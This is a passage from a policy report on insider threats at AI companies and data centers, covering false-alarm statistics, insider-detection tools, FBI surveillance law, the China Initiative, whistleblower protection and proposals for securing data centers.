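Measures against theft can get in the way of recovery. RAND lists extra copies of sensitive data among the things thieves can exploit, and at level 4 many working copies expire automatically. Level 5 allows no exceptions to its strictest rules, even when systems are down. These rules suit secrets that a company would rather lose than leak, but an operator who applied them to everything might be unable to restore a damaged model. A reasonable compromise is to keep a few encrypted copies in separate places and require two people to open them.

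Thiergart says nobody really knows how long an AI company would need to recover from sabotage. Recovery could take days, weeks or months, and she worries that a company in a close race with a foreign rival might never catch up.

### Why most alarms are false

A company can also watch its whole workforce for signs of a malicious insider. But such insiders are rare, so even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent people.

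Suppose a company has 10,000 workers, two of them malicious, and uses a test that catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, the test flags about two malicious workers and 100 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of those flagged are malicious. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many malicious insiders a typical AI company has.

| Stage | Malicious people | Innocent people | Share who are malicious |
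|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 2 | 9,998 | 0.02% |
| Flagged by the first check | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Still flagged after an independent second check | 1.6 | 5 | 24% |
| Still flagged after a second check that repeats many of the first one's mistakes | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |

The independent second check keeps 90% of the guilty people on the list and 5% of the innocent ones. This makes the list much more useful, but three-quarters of the people left on it are innocent, and the chance of catching a given insider falls from 90% to 81%.

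The two checks are hard to make independent because the same unusual but harmless behavior often triggers both. An engineer on a confidential project may work at night and open files her colleagues never touch. The software flags her, and an analyst reviewing the same records finds them strange too. The analyst also knows that the software flagged her, which makes innocent explanations seem less likely. If the second check flags half of the innocent people the software flagged, instead of 5%, only about 3% of the people flagged by both are guilty.

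Decoys, which are fake files or accounts that nobody has a reason to open, can provide different evidence, though an honest employee may still stumble on one. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study, examines how much evidence from decoys an employer should require before accusing someone. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed insider is compared with a false accusation. Raising the threshold may not reduce false accusations if the employer makes up for it by adding decoys or watching for longer.

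A tip from an intelligence agency can help more than rechecking the company's own records, because it may come from a foreign spy's messages or payments. Suppose an agency reliably learns that a foreign service is paying one of the 20 people who maintain a site's cooling system. Applied to those 20, the original test would flag, on average, 0.9 guilty people and 0.2 innocent ones, so about 83% of the people flagged would be guilty. If the tip has only a 50% chance of being true, the figure is still about 70%.

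The company now has far fewer innocent people to test, although the test itself is no better. Real tips may be vaguer or out of date, and if an agency keeps its tip secret, the company still has the original 10,000 people to test.

### Does automated monitoring work?

The best public evidence from a real workplace comes from Google, where a system described in *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) has looked for insider threats since 2018. It compares an employee's role and usual coworkers with those of the people who normally open a particular document, database table or internal website, and a poor match raises the employee's suspicion score. Google had few real cases to learn from, so its engineers paired one employee's profile with another's activity and trained the system to tell these artificial mismatches from real records.

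In a test of Facade, a system for detecting insider threats, 15 employees spent two weeks posing as malicious insiders and looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. In one scenario, they looked for AI research, including source code and model weights. The researchers report that Facade can detect such attackers with a false alarm rate below 0.01% per person per day. A system this strict misses more insiders, but the researchers accept this because analysts would stop paying attention if it raised too many alarms.

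The time unit of the false-alarm rate matters a great deal. Google has more than 100,000 employees, so a rate of 0.01% a day would mean about ten false alarms daily, which is also the researchers' limit on daily reviews. A company of 10,000 would have about one a day, or 365 a year. If two insiders each set off one alarm that year, only about 0.5% of the alarms would be true. That is still workable, since a reviewer can check one case a day without accusing anyone. At a daily rate of 1%, the same company would have 100 false alarms a day.

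Facade's results come from Google itself, and the test suited the system because the volunteers looked for information outside their own jobs, which is what Facade is designed to detect. Facade was already running when Ding began copying files, but his job gave him access to much of the kind of information he stole, so his activity may not have registered as unusual. Facade analyzes digital records, so it wouldn't detect a technician damaging a pump.

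Laboratory results are less encouraging, though most involve artificial data and older AI models. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), two language models had the same overall score for identifying insiders, but one wrongly flagged 2% of normal cases and the other 81%. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 flagged all four insider records in a set of 385, but also 39 harmless ones. Insiders were about 50 times as common in that test as in the 10,000-person example. At the same error rate, the company in that example would wrongly flag about 1,000 people. This is why *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms at a realistic rate of attacks.

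A tool that detects insider threats at one company may also fail at another. In simulations reported in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), an email analysis method tuned on messages from the energy company Enron found nothing useful in another organization's emails until the researchers retrained it. An AI company that buys such a tool should first test it on its own records.

Field results look better when the problem is common. *ADR* (2026) describes a company's monitoring of AI agents, in which 49% of the alerts sent to human reviewers were false. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers. The most frequent real problem was exposed passwords and other credentials. These exposures are much more common than sabotage, so the result is weak evidence of how well a similar system would find a malicious employee.

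Insiders have been a concern at nuclear sites for decades. In cases where the circumstances are known, thieves of nuclear material have nearly always been insiders or had help from one. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory posted in May 2026, reviews AI tools for these sites, from identity checks and fatigue detection to systems that track nuclear material. It covers research and commercial products but includes no trial of its own at a nuclear plant.

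One paper concludes that nobody should use AI to predict who will become an insider threat, because cases are rare, data are sparse and a false accusation does serious harm. AI should only inform the trained people who make the decision. A tool that flags a checkable problem, such as a criminal record, is easier to evaluate than one that scores a person's trustworthiness. Human review is only a partial safeguard, since people tend to trust automated results too much.

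DCSA is taking a similar approach with cleared contractors and government staff. James Shappell, the head of its insider threat center, said the agency uses AI to identify risks earlier but keeps a human involved, according to MeriTalk. He described plans rather than results, so his remarks don't show how often the tools are right.

### Helping troubled employees

If fewer than 2% of flagged people are guilty, the first response to an alarm should do little harm to an innocent person. A manager can ask what is wrong, settle a pay dispute, offer leave or temporarily move the person away from critical equipment. Suspending 100 people to stop two would damage the company and give some of the other 98 a reason to resent it.

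Support may also prevent attacks. Many of the saboteurs studied had quarreled at work or had personal problems before they acted, which gives an employer time to help. RAND's level 2 includes a protected way for staff to report security concerns, and people are more likely to use it if they expect their colleague to get help rather than lose a job. MeriTalk reports that many insider threat programs have paid more attention to employees' wellbeing since the pandemic, though that doesn't show that the change has prevented any sabotage. Support also won't stop someone like Ding, who wanted a career and a company of his own.

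Heavy surveillance could discourage employees from seeking help. RAND's level 4 includes a program that combines door records, travel, meetings and messages, and it requires some employees to disclose personal relationships that could expose them to pressure. An employee who expects anything he tells his manager to end up in a security file may hide a debt or a divorce. He may also come to resent the company, and resentment is a common motive for sabotage. Surveillance could plausibly cause some of the grievances it is meant to detect, but this is an inference from motives and doesn't show that monitoring has turned an honest worker into a saboteur.

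## What may the FBI lawfully monitor, and what does monitoring cost employees and protesters?

An employer can usually read messages on its own systems without asking a judge. The FBI must follow stricter rules, partly because it can put people in prison and partly because it spied on civil rights and antiwar groups in the 1950s and 1960s. Its main rulebook is the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* (2008). The guidelines divide the bureau's work into assessments, preliminary investigations and full investigations, and agents may use more intrusive methods as their evidence grows.

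| | Assessment | Preliminary investigation | Full investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts needed | An authorized purpose, such as preventing a federal crime, but no particular evidence | Any information or allegation that a crime or a national security threat may exist | Specific facts that reasonably indicate one |
| Methods | Public information, government records, interviews, informants, watching people in public, and subpoenas for the names behind phone or email accounts | All of these, plus undercover operations, lie detector tests, and wider demands for records | Every lawful method, including wiretaps and searches of homes |
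| Time limit | None, but supervisors review most assessments every 30 days | Six months, with extensions | None |

Members of Congress and outside groups fear that the FBI could abuse assessments because agents need so little to open one, according to GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026). FBI policy describes the standard as less than "information or allegation", though agents can't rely on groundless speculation, or solely on someone's ethnicity, religion or political speech. The policy gives the example of a marina owner who reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat and asked for charts. That isn't enough for an assessment, but it may be if the men also asked him to circle military bases and nuclear power plants on the charts.

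By the same reasoning, photographing a data center from the road gives agents no reason to open an assessment, but asking a guard when the night patrol ends may give them one.

From 2018 through 2024, the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments, or roughly 50 a day. In nearly all of them, it looked into particular activities, people or groups, and it turned 14% of these assessments into investigations. FBI officials told GAO that many of the leads turn out not to be credible.

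An assessment can also begin with a place instead of a suspect. Under the guidelines, the bureau should protect likely targets of spies and terrorists without waiting for a threat. Agents could therefore help a data center's owner look for weaknesses without opening a file on anyone who works there.

Suppose a security chief reports that a cooling technician keeps entering rooms where he has no work. In an assessment, agents can check government records, interview his colleagues and follow him in public. If a colleague then says that a stranger offered the technician money for access, that is enough for a preliminary investigation, in which an agent could pose as another buyer. Payments from a foreign front company would probably justify a full investigation, in which agents could ask a judge for permission to search his home.

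A technician can't sue agents for breaking the guidelines, because the guidelines create no rights that a court will enforce. He would have to show that the agents violated the Constitution or a statute.

### What can a company hand over?

Agents may accept whatever a company lawfully volunteers, even during an assessment. An AI company can usually give them door records, camera footage, personnel files and messages from its internal systems, especially if it has told employees to expect monitoring. State privacy laws may restrict some of this.

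The company has less freedom to share its customers' data. The Stored Communications Act generally stops companies that carry the public's messages from voluntarily giving the contents to the government, except in cases such as a life-threatening emergency. Courts haven't settled how far the act covers conversations with a chatbot, but AI companies generally want a warrant before releasing those conversations. An engineer's messages to colleagues and his questions to the company's public chatbot could therefore be protected differently, even though the same company holds both.

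If FBI agents ask a company to search an employee's bag or personal phone, a court may treat the company as acting for the government and apply the constitutional limits on searches. Those limits usually do not apply when a company searches for its own reasons and calls the FBI afterward.

### When do agents need a judge?

The FBI generally needs a warrant to search a home, read private messages or get a long record of where a phone has been. To get one, agents have to show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For a wiretap, they must also explain why less intrusive methods have failed or would probably fail.

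In spying cases, agents can instead apply to a secret court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). They must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If the target is an American, the evidence must generally also involve a possible crime, and it can't consist solely of speech that the First Amendment protects.

FISA defines both citizens and lawful permanent residents as "US persons." Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of recording OpenAI's meetings, is a permanent resident, according to Mint, so he gets the same protection as an American-born colleague and more than an engineer on a temporary work visa.

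Section 702 of FISA has let the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agency can't target an American this way, but it picks up what Americans write to the people it targets. If an AI engineer emails a foreign intelligence officer, the email may be in a government database before anyone suspects the engineer. Officials can search the database for an American's name, under rules that Congress tightened in 2024.

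Executive Order 12333 restricts the intelligence agencies further. They may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and a separate law bars the CIA from police and internal security work. But an agency that lawfully learns of a bribe to an American technician can tell the FBI.

### Which crimes could a thief or saboteur be charged with?

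The table simplifies the main federal offenses. The terms are maximums, and actual sentences are usually much shorter.

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | Theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years | Linwei Ding, whose convictions on these counts the judge threw out |
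| Trade secret theft | Theft for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, by a person who intends or knows that it will hurt the owner | 10 years | Ding, convicted |
| Computer damage | Deliberate damage to a computer without authorization | Usually 10 years | Davis Lu, convicted |
| Unlawful interception | Deliberate recording of a private conversation without the consent of anyone in it | 5 years | Alfozan, awaiting trial |
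| Sabotage of national defense premises | Deliberate damage to defense material, premises or utilities, with intent to harm the national defense | 20 years, or life if someone dies | No known case at an AI data center |

The hacking law is of limited use against insiders who steal. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that an employee doesn't break the law by opening files he has permission to open, even if his motive is bad. Prosecutors therefore need trade secret law to charge an engineer who copies his own team's work. The hacking law's ban on damaging computers still covers insiders, as Lu's conviction shows.

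It is uncertain whether the sabotage law protects a privately owned AI data center. The law doesn't require government ownership. Its definition of defense material covers items from ammunition to livestock, including articles "suitable for" the government's use in national defense. Defense premises include the places where people make or store such material. A prosecutor could argue that a campus running models for the Pentagon meets these definitions, or that it is a utility supplying the military with communications. But Congress wrote the definitions for physical goods and telegraph lines, and no court seems to have applied them to an AI model. The argument would be weakest for a campus that only trains commercial chatbots.

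Proving intent could be harder still. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at a Tennessee complex where the government stores weapons-grade uranium, then painted slogans and splashed blood on a building. A jury convicted them of sabotage, but an appeals court overturned those convictions in 2015 because the evidence didn't show that the activists meant to interfere with the country's ability to fight or defend itself. A technician who wrecks a chiller because he hates his manager would have a stronger version of the same defense.

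Other federal laws cover arson and bombing of commercial property, and serious damage to energy facilities, which might include a data center's substation. The clearest gap is mechanical damage done by hand, without a fire, a computer or a foreign sponsor. Someone who ruins a private company's pumps this way may have committed only a state crime, and local police would then lead the case.

The FBI's national security powers might not fill that gap, because the guidelines count sabotage as a national security threat only when the saboteur acts for a foreign power, organization or person.

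### What did the "anti-tech extremism" records contain?

In May 2026 the magazine WIRED described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished records from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, which are regional offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Tom's Hardware calls the records leaked, but the Miami Herald reports that they came from public records requests.

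A New York intelligence bureau warned that within five years AI could fuel large protests that turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* points out that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" appears in none of the FBI's or the department's public guides to domestic extremism and groups together people with very different beliefs. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, the subjects ranged from followers of Ziz LaSota, a group authorities have linked to several killings, to town halls and budget meetings.

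Some of the danger is real. The records include the Northern Virginia warning about data centers, and two attacks had already taken place in April 2026. An agency would be negligent to ignore a list like the one reported after the attack on Sam Altman's home. According to SOFX, the Justice Department said investigators found a document titled "Your Last Warning" that listed AI executives the suspect allegedly meant to target.

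Monitoring town halls and budget meetings is harder to justify, because nearly everyone who attends them to oppose a data center is acting lawfully. Seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center near their homes, according to Tom's Hardware, so opposition alone doesn't help investigators identify an arsonist.

The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes, or who threaten national security. That fairly describes its investigations, but the FBI also conducts assessments, which need no evidence of a crime. Its statement also doesn't cover the fusion centers, whose staff can write reports on local protests without following the attorney general's guidelines, because those apply only to the FBI.

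The guidelines that govern the FBI forbid agents to collect information on Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The protection for protesters depends heavily on the word "solely". An agent who says he is also looking for possible violence at a rally has a second purpose, and a supervisor may be the only person who ever asks how serious that purpose was.

Critics also say the records treated photography and protest as warning signs. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that suspicious activity reports are often about vague or innocent behavior and let officers "see what they want to see". In an earlier case, in 2004, guards in Boston stopped James Prigoff, a photographer in his seventies, for taking pictures of a famous painted gas tank, and an FBI agent later came looking for him at his home in California. He and others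 sued over the federal standard for these reports, which lets officers report photography in suspicious circumstances. An appeals court upheld the standard in 2019.

Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* reproduces WIRED's opening paragraphs, which connect the monitoring to National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which Trump signed in September 2025. WIRED describes the memorandum as an instruction to target people for their views. The text is somewhat narrower. It directs investigators toward political violence, but lists anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and hostility to Christianity among the beliefs behind that violence. An analyst who takes the list literally could easily start by looking for people with those beliefs rather than for signs of violence.

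The Counter Extremism Project suggests looking instead for a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to attack and steps toward doing so. Under that test, a photograph matters if the same person has also threatened the site or tried its gates at night. The group adds that treating lawful opponents as extremists could convince a few of them that peaceful protest is pointless. That effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it among opponents of data centers.

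There is better evidence that surveillance discourages lawful behavior in general. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how extensive the NSA's monitoring was. People who speak against a data center at a public meeting are much more exposed than people who read an encyclopedia.

### What did the China Initiative do to scientists?

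The best-documented attempt to find foreign spies among American researchers began in November 2018, when the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage. In many later cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs, not of stealing anything.

MIT Technology Review counted 77 China Initiative cases and about 150 defendants by December 2021. Almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the cases included charges of economic espionage or trade secret theft. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but that figure makes the initiative look weaker than it was, because many defendants were in China, where prosecutors couldn't reach them.

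It did catch at least one important spy, Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to get aircraft engine secrets from GE Aviation through one of its engineers. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. GE Aviation cooperated with the FBI, much as an AI company would have to.

The cases against academics went badly for prosecutors. They dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. Agents watched Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee for nearly two years, but a jury couldn't agree on a verdict and a judge later acquitted him. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, was guilty of lying about his income from China, but nobody accused him of spying.

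Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021 to 2022. About 72% didn't feel safe as researchers, and 61% had considered leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the pandemic had increased hostility toward Asian Americans, so these results can't be attributed entirely to the China Initiative. But the researchers found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by about 75% after the initiative began, and most of those who left went to China.

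The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its National Security Division, said that he had found no bias in the prosecutions but that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful perception. In 2024 the House voted to create a similar program, but the bill didn't become law.

A repeat could hurt AI companies more than it hurt universities. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had gone to college in China, slightly more than had gone to college in the United States. If a campaign to protect American AI led even a tenth of those Chinese-educated researchers to return to China, it would gain their knowledge without espionage.

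### Should AI companies look harder at foreign employees?

Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that wants democratic oversight of AI. She told Fox News in 2026 that weak federal oversight of AI companies and their foreign staff was a national security threat. Mint reports her warning alongside the Alfozan and Ding cases. Both men are foreign nationals, but neither case has been proven to be state espionage.

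A Twitter case supports her argument better, because it involved a government that evidently found it worthwhile to recruit inside a technology company. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager at Twitter, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he took money and an expensive watch in exchange for information about the kingdom's critics. They also charged his colleague Ali Alzabarah, who they said had looked up thousands of accounts, but he had already fled to Saudi Arabia.

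Foreign ties can also be a risk when an employee is loyal, because a government can threaten an engineer's parents if they live within its reach. It has less power over someone whose whole family is in Ohio. Good vetting can protect the engineer, because a company that knows about the pressure can help him report it or move him to work that interests the foreign government less. The vetting help offered in NSPM-11 could give companies information they don't have.

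Scrutinizing people by birthplace is still a poor method. Suppose 2,000 of a company's 5,000 employees are foreign-born and one of them works for a foreign intelligence service. The company would have to investigate 1,999 innocent people and would miss an American who took a bribe. Abouammo was an American citizen, as was John Murray Rowe Jr., the defense engineer who offered secrets to a man he thought was a Russian agent.

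If only 200 employees can copy the model weights or change the cooling controls, the company can check all 200 for foreign pressure, debts and secret outside jobs, wherever they come from. This would require a tenth as many investigations and would cover the people who could do the most damage.

The law also favors this approach. Employers generally can't reject people because of their national origin, or prefer citizens to permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. Export rules can impose such a requirement, because showing certain technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But those rules don't restrict permanent residents, so they wouldn't have kept Alfozan out of OpenAI.

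Being wrongly dismissed also harms visa holders more than Americans. An engineer on the common H-1B visa who loses his job usually has 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the country. This gives him good reason not to report a suspicious approach from his home country if he thinks that reporting it could put him under suspicion.

### How can a whistleblower look like an insider threat?

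An employee who plans to report his company may quarrel with managers, open files outside his usual work, copy some of them and talk to outsiders. A thief may do the same. Software such as Google's Facade could flag either one, but the security team wouldn't know the motive.

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell a leaker from an employee raising security concerns. The company reportedly accused him of leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice. He also said the company had told him he was fired in large part for a memo to board members about its weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. The public can't settle the dispute without the records, but other employees could easily have concluded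 that warning the board was risky.

Several laws protect whistleblowers, and each has limits:

- The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover giving the secret to a journalist.
- Securities laws protect people who report fraud against investors. A company that misled investors about its security might qualify, but one that was merely careless might not.
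- Federal contracting law protects contractors' employees who report serious mismanagement of a government contract, or a substantial danger to public health or safety.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the most advanced AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks.

A contractor's technician who thinks the cooling controls are dangerously easy to tamper with could fall outside all four. No general federal rule requires better controls, so he may have no violation to report, and SB 53 wasn't written for people in his job.

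Stronger protection could also give thieves an excuse, since someone caught with confidential files can claim he was about to call a regulator. The word "solely" in the trade secrets law limits this excuse, because a court can ask whom he contacted and whether the files had anything to do with his complaint, which would be hard to show for two thousand pages of chip designs. A company can ask the same questions before it accuses anyone, ideally through a lawyer who doesn't report to the manager the employee has criticized.

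### Would the proposed safeguards work?

The most useful safeguard would be to require individual suspicion, meaning that an agency must have a specific fact about a person before it records his name as a possible threat. This rule would have kept out people who only attended a budget meeting, but it would still have allowed records on Alfozan, whom cameras had allegedly filmed near the conference room, and on a man with a list of executives to attack. Agents would start later on some real plots. They could offset some of that delay by studying vulnerable sites, which requires no file on anyone.

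Limits on how long agencies keep information are harder to get right. Department of Justice guidelines require the FBI to retain information from every stage of an inquiry, whether or not it helped a case, under a plan that the National Archives approves. From 2018 through 2024, the bureau closed about 107,000 assessments of activities, people or groups without opening an investigation, so its files may include many innocent people. The rule for federally funded criminal intelligence databases is stricter. A person's name can be held only on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and staff must review or delete the entry within five years. But agencies often keep tips and suspicious activity reports in other systems that the rule doesn't cover.

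Deleting reports quickly would also harm people. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how the FBI had assessed people who later carried out terrorist attacks, and recommended that the bureau study ways to revisit closed cases. Spies are also patient, so one odd consulting offer may mean little until a colleague gets another three years later. Agencies could reasonably keep reports of suspected foreign recruitment for a decade and delete reports of lawful protest within months.

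Few FBI assessments receive independent review. The Justice Department checks a sample of national security assessments at each field office about once every four years. Between those visits, the bureau relies on staff to report their own mistakes. GAO counted about 160 serious mistakes over six years, or roughly one for every 700 assessments. The FBI says self-reporting probably misses some violations, and it agreed to GAO's three recommendations for finding and fixing more of them.

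The Justice Department also oversees the FBI, so its reviewers aren't fully independent. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a separate agency that examines counterterrorism programs, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed three members. The administration has also weakened safeguards in AI policy. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complains that NSPM-11 has no framework for protecting rights, although the memorandum it replaced had a detailed one. The old framework governed how agencies use AI, so its loss would matter if they used AI to vet company employees.

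Review can be simpler inside a company. Before suspending an employee, the company can have someone outside the security team look at the evidence, and can let the employee see as much of it as possible and respond. This would slow some cases, but in the meantime the company could remove the employee's access to critical systems while still paying them.

The least burdensome safeguard would be for the FBI to publish yearly counts of how many assessments concerned AI companies or data centers, how many began with a protest or an employee's foreign ties, and how many became investigations. It would need to combine very small counts, because a foreign intelligence service with one recruit at an AI company could see a count of one and conclude that the FBI had found him. If few assessments became investigations, that wouldn't prove abuse, since checking false tips is part of the job, but the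 FBI should explain any sharp difference in that rate between foreign-born and other employees. At present even the national totals are hard to get. GAO marked its report for official use only, and the public can read it because the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, posted a copy.

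## What would protecting AI data centers like defense plants require?

A company that builds missiles accepts government inspectors because it wants the contract, which gives it classified information to protect. The owner of an AI data center often has no such contract or classified information. To protect these data centers in a similar way, the government would first have to choose which sites to cover and find a legal basis for covering them. It could then decide what the owners must do and what help they would get in return.

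### Which sites should the rules cover?

A rule covering every data center would be the hardest to enforce, even though it would be the easiest to write. The United States has several thousand data centers, and most do ordinary work such as hosting websites and payroll records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is already well behind on reviews of cleared sites, so adding thousands more would leave its inspectors less time for the few that matter most.

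A size threshold is more practical. The American Security Project recommends the one in Executive Order 14318, a July 2025 order on data center permits, which covers AI facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. A power connection that large is hard to hide, and the biggest sites are the hardest to replace.

But a site's size is a better guide to the harm from sabotage than to the harm from theft. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They fit on a few ordinary drives, and a research office with a small cluster of chips may hold the same weights as a gigawatt campus.

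The government could instead cover sites that hold the most capable models. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to classify AI systems by how advanced they are, who uses them and how much harm a failure could do. Choosing sites this way would reflect the danger better than choosing them by megawatts. But inspectors can't tell from outside a building which model it holds, and a company can move a model overnight, so officials would depend on companies to keep a list of covered sites current. That list would also be valuable to a spy.

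A simpler test is whether a data center does government work, which already brings some duties. Commercial cloud services that host federal AI systems must meet the physical security requirements of FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. These rules do not cover a campus that only trains commercial models, even if the army later relies on one of them.

The tests can be combined. A minimum size makes sense for rules about power, cooling and emergency plans, while rules about model weights should apply wherever a company keeps a copy.

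### What could oblige an owner to take part?

The current arrangement is mostly voluntary, which lets agencies start at once and imposes no burden on unwilling companies. IAPS makes the standard economic argument against relying on it, which is that a model's owner will probably spend too little on preventing theft because it doesn't bear the harm to the country and to its competitors. OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities about its 2023 breach because it judged that the hacker had no link to a foreign government. An agency with access to secret intelligence might have concluded otherwise.

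Pentagon contracts are the closest match to the system that protects defense plants. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The requirements must address risks that include insiders and suppliers. But a company can avoid them by declining the work, and one that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers may do so if the requirements are expensive to meet.

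Leases on federal land can impose conditions too. *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would require the defense secretary to make a formal certification before allowing anyone to build or run a data center on the department's land. The text mentions a "kick out" clause for sites that pose an unacceptable risk to military readiness or national security. As a landlord, the government can set rules about guards and visitors without a new national law, but most of the largest AI campuses are on private land.

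The president could designate AI data centers as a critical infrastructure sector without waiting for Congress. The American Security Project wants to make them the seventeenth sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the designation to cover the whole AI sector, including model developers, chip designers and chip factories. Either designation would give the sector a lead agency to coordinate with companies and assess their risks.

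Officials have refused such requests before. CISA tests whether a proposed sector has a common function, whether its loss would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave a gap and whether coordination would help. CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy this way, but neither became a sector when President Biden renewed the list in 2024. Senior officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't unique enough.

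Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that no existing regulator covers AI's risks and that threats such as the theft of model weights have no parallel elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for models but much less so for buildings, because a damaged electrical transformer outside a data center is like one anywhere else. The objection about space also applies to AI, which the group describes as embedded in government, finance and energy.

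Designation also gives an agency less power than supporters of designation sometimes imply. Water is already a critical infrastructure sector, but when the Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. An agency would need a law that clearly allows it to fine a data center for poor vetting.

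The electric grid has such a law. Utilities must confirm a person's identity and check seven years of criminal history before giving that person unescorted access to their more important control systems. They must also have a plan for managing risks from suppliers. Because these rules protect the power supply rather than secrets, they are a better model for guarding chillers than the rules for defense contractors. Even with these rules, the grid's standards body gave insiders the highest scores for likelihood and impact in its January 2026 assessment, according to the American Security Project.

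The government could also build its own sites and set the entry rules there, but that would not make commercial sites any safer. The Trump administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is a little more than Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle alone.

### Three sets of proposals

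The three organizations agree on more than their different starting points suggest.

| | IAPS | Americans for Responsible Innovation | American Security Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to cover | AI data centers, at several levels of protection | The whole AI sector | AI data centers above 100 megawatts |
| Main lever | A NIST standard, used in government purchasing and export rules | Designation, followed by enforceable standards | Designation, followed by federal minimum standards |
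| Staff | No separate main recommendation | A task force to audit personnel security | Physical security standards |
| Suppliers | Map Chinese components and replace them | Give the lead agency a role in securing supply chains | Map dependence on water and power |
| Incidents | Share breaches and near misses | Require reports under a 2022 cyber law | The same, plus permanent legal protection for sharing |
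| Research | Two new managers at DARPA | DARPA grants | More research on water systems and on keeping government computing running |

IAPS drew on 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security, and its proposals are the most technical. It wants NIST to write a standard that begins with current best practice and later adds stricter levels, up to one that could protect against a capable foreign state. Customers and insurers could use a published standard to compare sites, and builders could include the protections in their plans, which usually costs less than adding them afterward.

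DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would get one manager for the security of AI hardware and another for physical supply chains. Their work would include protecting chips against side-channel attacks, in which a thief measures a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Companies may not do this research on their own because their competitors would benefit too. More secure chips would do little to prevent sabotage by a disgruntled technician with access to the cooling system.

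The American Security Project puts the extra cost of cyber and physical defenses at $2 billion by 2030. That amount would be easy to afford if spread over many campuses that each cost billions. The figure calls for caution, however, because the group cites a property adviser's guide to data center costs as its source.

None of the three gives the FBI a task in its main recommendations. This gap is surprising because CISA could receive a report about a bribed engineer but couldn't investigate the foreign officer who paid him.

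By mid-November 2026 the government had adopted some of these measures. NSPM-11 offers intelligence sharing to willing companies, and the new restrictions on foreign power equipment deal with part of the supplier problem. AI data centers still aren't a sector of their own. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for high-security data center standards for military and intelligence use, but the American Security Project wrote 11 months later that nobody had produced them. There is no public sign of the two DARPA posts.

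### What is in the latest defense and intelligence bills?

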